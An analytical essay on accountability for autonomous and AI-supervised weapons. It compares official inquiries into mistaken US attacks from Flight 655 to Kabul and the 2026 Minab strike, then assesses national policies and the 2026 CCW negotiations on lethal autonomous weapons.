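Field reports can't show how often remote supervision works, because they rarely include failures. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with target lock. Sixty hit the marked target, 25 miss harmlessly and 15 hit something else. If the unit publishes 20 videos, all of drones hitting the marked target, viewers see a perfect record. An independent estimate would need data from all 100 flights.

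Opinions about reliability differ widely, and neither side has much data. UNIDIR's article predicts that drones like the Kargu-2 would fail "constantly" in a setting as complex as Libya, while STM announces direct hits. Neither provides a count of failures in combat.

The link that lets an operator supervise a drone may also be how the army receives evidence of a strike. When jamming cuts the video, the army stops receiving a record of the drone's view, and the explosion probably destroys any record on board. If the drone's target then shifts from a tank to an ambulance, the army may have no log of the change to release or withhold. Filming from a second drone at a safe distance, or saving the operator's last image before the link failed, could preserve some evidence.

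An army could publish useful figures without revealing how its weapons work. It could report how often drones lost their link before impact, how often they hit something other than the marked target, and how often operators cancelled an attack. For systems like Lavender and Maven, the most useful figures would be the typical time people spent on each target and the share of suggestions they rejected.

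## Who answered for past mistaken attacks

Armies seldom publish such figures, but they have published inquiries into some of their worst mistakes. These inquiries can be used to test an assumption behind human override, that somebody will answer for a wrongful attack if a human could have stopped it. American forces carried out all four attacks compared here. Each time a person decided to fire, and so had more control than the operator in the truck case, who could only veto. Computers did much of the target tracking or identification in the 1988 and 2003 attacks, while people did it in 2015 and 2021.

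### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship used Aegis, a network of radar and computers that displays the speed, height and course of approaching aircraft.

The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched, which destroyed the airliner 9 miles away. The crew also remembered seeing a radio code that only military aircraft send, but the fact-checking site Snopes notes that every console showed a code that civilian aircraft use too. The ship had sent seven warnings on emergency frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies, where an airline pilot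 was most likely to respond.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry corrected the first official account that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. When some of his findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors rather than on Aegis, and that the Navy's leaders had been worried about the system's reputation. But the Pentagon decided to modify the displays, which suggests that their design had made the data too easy to misread. Blaming the sailors resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that nobody punished the crew.

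Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the mistakes did not come from negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had reported one administrative censure. In a memo attached to Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Carlucci wrote that the censure "should be withdrawn".

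Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in May 1989, alleging that it had breached three treaties and had neither accepted responsibility nor compensated the victims. The court never ruled, because the two governments settled in February 1996 and withdrew the case. Under the court's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, but only $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The total also covered unrelated matters, such as money held in old bank accounts, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996).

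The agreement mentions American "deep regret" but contains no admission of liability, and the two governments agreed that it would set no legal precedent. Iran gave up all further claims over the airliner. The families' compensation thus came from a deal between governments more than seven years after the attack and did not depend on whether anyone aboard the ship was to blame.

### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

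Aegis had the correct data about the airliner. In the next case, the machine was wrong and the humans believed it.

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and their failure to answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend, and its equipment for answering the signal had a fault that the cockpit instruments probably did not show.

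The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, fifteen times as long as the operator in the truck case had. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The crew also had few other sources of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the weapon fired by itself. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Having a minute to check the machine's answer was of limited use because the crew relied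 mainly on the same machine for information.

The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves, the missile criteria, the training, the aircraft's route and the faulty equipment. Many people must have been responsible for these factors, but the summary names none of them and mentions no punishment or compensation. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reported that the US Army had still not released its findings.

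The Register (2004) quotes an inquiry that described the American troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology", whereas the British summary says the crew were fully trained. Either way, much of the responsibility seems to belong to the people who trained or deployed them.

Eleven days after the Tornado was destroyed, a Patriot shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Matthew Miller claims that an unforeseeable accident can happen only once with a given weapon, but this holds only if investigators have time to find the cause before the next accident. The British inquiry took 12 months. Even if the two accidents had the same cause, which is uncertain, the army would have needed to find it within eleven days to prevent the second.

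### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. US military investigators counted 30 dead. MSF later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

The gunship was supporting American special forces and Afghan troops, and its intended target was a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. The crew instead found the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had received by radio. *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (Hickman, 2016) states that the crew watched the site for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds over half an hour. MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew could not readily check it in flight.

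The crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff told several American officials that the hospital was under attack. Their messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground, who could stop the gunship, understood what was happening. The commander stopped the attack at about 2:38. If the crew fired at a steady rate, about 130 of the 211 rounds came after the first call.

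A simple program with the no-strike list might have prevented the attack. Arkin's ethical governor could catch this kind of mistake, because the hospital's location was enough to rule out firing. After the attack, the military began loading the list into aircraft systems before take-off.

General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command denied that this amounted to a war crime, a label it described as typically reserved for intentional acts. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) gives the penalties:

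- one officer suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan
- seven letters of reprimand
- six people sent to counselling
- two people sent for retraining.

Nobody faced criminal charges for the Kunduz airstrike. Senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. A reprimand, one such measure, can still end an officer's chances of promotion.

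Hickman had blamed "leadership failures at many levels". Campbell rejected several of his general findings because they concerned matters "unrelated to the proximate cause", or the most direct cause of the attack. Such a narrow focus can favour leaders whose mistakes came days earlier. But a general was among those whose conduct came under review, and Campbell also approved a recommendation that headquarters should accept the risk of the attacks they have authority to approve, instead of passing it down to their units. Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime* that the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry.

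The United States made "condolence payments" to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. The Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack* reports payments of $3,000 for each person wounded and $6,000 for each killed. Zabihullah Niazi, a nurse who lost an eye and an arm, called his payment "insulting", according to WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined In Mistaken Airstrikes On Afghan Hospital* (2016). At $6,000 each, payments for all 42 deaths would have totaled $252,000, about what the 1996 settlement provided for a single passenger.

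### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A team in Qatar had followed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as he drove around the city and wrongly identified him as a threat (Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*).

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the attack. He found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch, but the team had not seen it. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Once the team thought Ahmadi was a terrorist, ordinary errands could look suspicious. The effect is much like that of automation bias, except that the initial mistake did not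 have to come from a machine.

Said called the Kabul drone strike "an honest mistake" and found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). His review recommended no discipline, though The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* notes that commanders could still impose it. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check his reasoning. The United States offered to pay the families, according to a headline listed with Al Jazeera's *No misconduct in deadly US drone attack in Kabul* (2021).

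It is hard to say why one honest mistake led to 16 penalties and the other to no recommended penalties. One possible reason is that the Kunduz hospital was on a list of places that nobody was supposed to attack, so investigators could compare the attack with a definite record, whereas no list identified Ahmadi as harmless. This would fit Seumas Miller's view that institutions make people answerable by giving them clear duties.

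### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The attack involved software that staff expected to catch their mistakes. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission, whose findings are not binding, reported reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

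The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so the account of its findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to these officials, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Satellite images going back nearly a decade showed that the site had changed. Palantir, which built Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. The company has since added tools to Maven that look for such problems.

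If these accounts are right, staff relied on supervision that nobody had clearly agreed to provide. Maven also helped cut some target-list work from hours to minutes, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold its findings until after the elections at the earliest. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

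### The four inquiries compared

The table leaves out Minab because the American findings remain unpublished.

| Attack | Human able to stop it | Cause found | Individual punished | Payment made | Liability admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Yes, the captain | Crew misread the data | No, and one censure withdrawn | $61.8 million for 248 victims' heirs | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, for about a minute | Broad missile criteria, faulty equipment, training, poor communications and other factors | None reported | None reported | None reported |
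| Kunduz, 2015 | Yes, the crew and the ground commander | Human errors, with process and equipment failures | 16 people, none in court | $3,000 or $6,000 per victim, and money for rebuilding | Some breaches of the law acknowledged, but payments described as condolences |
| Kabul, 2021 | Yes, the strike team | Errors in execution, confirmation bias, poor communication | None recommended | Offered | Mistake admitted, breach denied |

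The people who fired could have held fire in each attack, but none of the inquiries led to a reported criminal trial. They believed they were shooting at a fighter, a missile, a Taliban position or a terrorist, and that belief protected them because criminal law mostly punishes intended harm. An override only gives people the power to stop an attack, which they already had in these cases.

This is a good argument for adding a supervisory AI, because a clear and timely warning could correct the false belief or make it much harder to excuse. But the warning has to reach the right person and make sense to them. Aegis already displayed the airliner's height, and MSF's calls took 19 minutes to stop the gunship.

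Less automation did not reliably lead to more accountability either. People identified the target in both Kunduz and Kabul, but only the Kunduz attack led to reported punishments. This supports Heller's point that courts already convict no one for many deaths in ordinary warfare. Punishment also did not always come with higher payments. The heirs of Flight 655's passengers received far more per death than the families in Kunduz did, although nobody on the Vincennes was disciplined.

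It also matters who investigates. In three of the cases, the American military investigated its own forces, and senior officials could reject findings or withdraw a penalty. The British inquiry into the Tornado case represented the victims' side, but it had no power to discipline American soldiers.

Four cases can disprove the claim that an override always leads to punishment, but they cannot show how often it does. Even if they were a random sample, one punishment in four cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 81% (95% confidence interval). They are not random, because they are all famous attacks by one country's forces, selected for their differences and the availability of official findings. The victims, weapons and political pressure also varied, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automation. Successful overrides are also missing from the sample.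 For example, a Patriot crew that recognised a friendly aircraft and held fire would have left no wreck to investigate.

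## National rules and treaty negotiations

After each of those attacks, governments largely decided for themselves whom to punish and what to pay. A rule made in advance could limit that choice, for instance by requiring an override, a record of every attack or a named officer accountable for the weapon. A few states have adopted such rules for their own forces. The parties to the CCW have discussed international rules for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

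### The American directive

Under DoDD 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2018 the American government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. Judgement also doesn't require control. An officer who decides when, where and why to launch the truck drone exercises judgement over its attacks, even if nobody watches it afterwards.

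The directive is more specific elsewhere, requiring that people be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that shows unintended behaviour. Operators' displays must be "readily understandable" to anyone trained to use them. The military has to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Some defensive weapons, such as a gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles, are exempt if an operator supervises them. The truck drone would need the full review despite its operator, because it goes out looking for targets. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent, but Congress now requires notice of any waiver. It also requires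 a yearly report on the autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

If the drone turned out to be unfit for use, investigators would know which officials had approved it. The directive also requires auditable design documents, which would help them find out what went wrong. But it doesn't require anyone to accept responsibility for a particular attack. It is only an internal policy, so the families in the truck could not sue over a breach. The update that President Trump ordered in 2026 could also remove any of these requirements.

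### Limits set by AI suppliers

Some suppliers have tried to set their own limits. In 2026 the American government pressed the AI developer Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibited using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Another developer, OpenAI, reached an agreement with the defence department that reportedly barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where human control was required. The military continued to use Claude during the war with Iran.

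Either limit might not keep a company's model out of the truck drone. The drone's operator provides human oversight, if four seconds is long enough to count. OpenAI's limit seems to apply only where some other rule requires human control, and the directive requires human judgement instead. A supplier could insist on a more precise condition, such as a minimum warning time. But a government that disliked the condition could buy from a competitor, and the families of people killed by the drone would normally have no right to enforce the supplier's contract with the army.

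### Australia, the United Kingdom and China

Australia's 2025 defence policy on AI comes closest to requiring that a named person be accountable. It does so through an "Accountable Officer" for each AI function, a role that Blycha and colleagues include in their design. The policy also bars anyone from transferring accountability to a technology, so the officer could not blame the supervisory AI.

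This would be better than searching for someone to blame after an attack, because the officer would know about the duty beforehand and have a strong reason to demand test results. But target recognition and supervision could count as separate functions, each with its own officer. If both systems mistook the refugees' truck for an army truck, each officer might say that the other's system should have caught the mistake. An army could prevent this by making one officer answerable for how the two systems work together.

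The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The truck drone has both, and its search zone and time limit might be enough to meet the British test even without its operator.

China proposed a very different test to the CCW in 2022, under which autonomous weapons are unacceptable if they have five features: they are lethal, no human takes part at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a working stop button is enough to make it acceptable, so the test would easily allow the truck drone and much worse weapons.

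### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the CCW's parties adopted 11 legally non-binding guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The main principle on accountability is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles also call for states to operate autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Others cover legal reviews, safeguards against hacking and theft, and risk assessment during design and testing.

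The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but they don't require an override. They rule out holding the machine accountable for the truck, but they don't help much in choosing between the operator, the commander and the engineer.

The expert group later concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). A chair's summary quoted in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* listed, as a possible basis for consensus, the requirement that a human "operator or commander" exercise judgement over the operational context. Because of the word "or", a state could satisfy this with a commander who sets limits before launch and no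 operator.

### Which weapons the 2026 report covers

In 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group met for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

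Paragraph 25 describes the weapons the report covers. A March version covered systems able to identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. On the last day, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the final wording. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, he explained that "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended.

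On this reading, the truck drone stays in the category even if a human can veto its attacks. Even the Altius, whose operator reportedly must make the final decision on each target, would probably be covered if it could attack without that decision. This approach is sensible because an army can change its rules overnight, and outsiders can't easily check which rules it is following.

In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group, for example by identifying a particular formation. A category of targets from which the weapon chooses doesn't qualify. The truck drone is therefore not exempt, because its commander chose only a type of vehicle. A Ukrainian drone that follows a tank its operator has marked probably is exempt.

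He called all this a working characterisation, and the Turkish delegate noted that paragraph 25 leaves room for future understandings. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a fair question about the characterisation.

### "Human judgement and control"

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (December 2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for what would ensure that these weapons comply with international humanitarian law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This could have legal consequences, because every state must already provide human control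 if existing law requires it, but a new duty would bind only the states that agree to it.

In March 2026 the American delegation reportedly opposed the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care". At the group's final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36, which covers the human role. By the last day the wording seems to have become "control and human judgment", the phrase the Turkish delegate used when discussing references throughout the text.

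The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" may be an accident of compromise, but it matters for a weapon with an AI supervisor. Under the new wording, a state could argue that the commander supplies the judgement before launch and the supervisory AI supplies the control afterwards. The older wording would have made this argument much harder, because "human" is naturally read as applying to both nouns. Other states would probably object to the argument, and Human Rights Watch still describes the requirement as human control and judgement.

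Some states think they accepted little. Turkey's delegate, for example, said these references set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. If that permission also covers attacks, the truck drone would comply even without its operator.

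### Accountability, deactivation and what states removed

The chair's April 2026 summary called for timely deactivation. The draft's accountability measures included some to help users understand how a weapon works. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures and argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The measures would help with moral blame in particular, since it is hard to blame a commander for relying on an AI supervisor without ever having learned that it shared the drone's blind spots.

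The July draft went further. As the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it, the draft would require these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and would require states to test them in realistic and variable environments. It would also ban their use where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. A state that had never tested how the drone and its supervisor fail together would have trouble showing that it could anticipate the effects.

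Much of this changed in the last week. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The adopted version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only IHL, whereas the draft covered all international law.

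The loss of traceability may hurt accountability most, because traceability was the best basis for requiring a log that investigators could use. Leaving out design and development draws attention away from the engineer who trained the supervisor on too few pictures of civilian trucks. The narrower scope could disappoint families whose best chance is in a human rights court, although human rights law still applies regardless of what the report omits. In den Bosch later told delegates that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement preserves part of the idea of predictability but doesn't create a record.

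### The November conference

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted the negotiations finished within one year.

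Support had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55%). By the middle of the conference, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reached 98. Although these counts come from campaigners and measure slightly different things, the upward trend is clear.

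The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal even if a majority supports it. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The parties reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

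Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told reporters that the parties were only putting off the problem for two more years.

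Both reactions are reasonable. Earlier mandates had produced principles and elements, and this one should produce the text of an instrument. But even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, the parties would still have to adopt it by consensus. It would then enter into force only after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only the states that accepted it.

Supporters could try to negotiate elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations in a resolution of the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, which states negotiated outside the CCW after the CCW's rules on mines fell short of a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way might influence them but would not bind them unless they joined.

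### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegate argued against new rules at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia holds that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but would let each state decide what form that control takes.

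There is a good argument for some flexibility in the rules. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, while an operator who must judge whether an enemy officer is surrendering may need minutes. A minimum warning time long enough for the operator would be impossible for the ship. General rules such as distinction also outlast particular technologies, and international humanitarian law already forbids a commander to send a drone onto a road where it can't tell army trucks from other trucks.

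Turkey also didn't want the report to require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, for commercial reasons. Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in keeping this material secret, but the families' lawyers might need some of it to show why both systems missed the truck. A treaty could protect secrets by having independent experts examine the material privately.

The ICRC's case for new rules begins with the fact that circumstances can change between choosing a target and hitting it. Its example is a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while an army borrows it to carry soldiers but may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore still wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but the group dropped it before July.

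It also stands by its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and worries that police would adopt such weapons and that armed groups or criminals would obtain them. IHL mostly doesn't cover policing, so Russia's reply that IHL is enough doesn't address the worry about police. Austria objects to leaving states to work out the details for themselves, because different national interpretations could undermine the law that all states claim to apply.

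The argument that new rules would improve accountability is persuasive but incomplete. Under existing law, a claimant has to show that the state failed to do something it reasonably could have done, and lawyers can argue for years about whether four seconds was a reasonable time to allow for human override. If a treaty required states to allow a tested minimum time for each kind of attack and to keep a log, a claimant could prove a violation much more easily. The ICRC's two additions restrict which targets autonomous weapons may attack. They would probably save more lives than any rule about logs, but they don't make a claim easier to prove, and they don't create a crime, a right to compensation or a court.

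### Whether the supervised drone would comply

| Text | Must someone be able to stop the weapon? | Must someone be named? | Would the drone pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Yes, if it shows unintended behaviour | For approving the weapon | Probably, after testing and senior review |
| Australian officer rule | No | Yes, for each function that uses AI | Yes, once the officers are named |
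| British test, 2022 | No, limits set beforehand can be enough | No | Yes |
| Chinese proposal, 2022 | Only weapons with all five features are clearly unacceptable | No | Yes |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | No | No, but there must be a human chain of command | Yes |
| Experts' work, 2026 | The chair's April summary called for timely deactivation | No, but people must remain responsible | Probably |
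| ICRC's additions, 2026 | No | No | Only against vehicles that are military by nature |

The drone largely complies with these texts because most of them require some form of human involvement but don't specify its quality. None specifies how many seconds an operator needs. The ICRC's restriction is the hardest to meet, and the veto doesn't help with it. An army could comply by attacking only purpose-built military trucks, not civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed, but the drone might still mistake the families' truck for a military one.

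If the drone failed to meet the rules, testing would be the most likely reason. If trials showed that trained operators needed seven seconds to notice and judge a warning, American officials could hardly approve a four-second window on the grounds that the override worked as intended in realistic conditions. Under the experts' report, other states could question whether a state that had skipped such trials understood its weapon's effects.

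The group that will draft the instrument could build on this by letting a state count a veto as human control only if trials showed that operators could use it in time when facing as many false alarms and drones as they would in war. The state would have to keep the results and name the officer who accepted them. Russia and the United States would probably resist such a clause, but it would not require either to give up a weapon whose override works.
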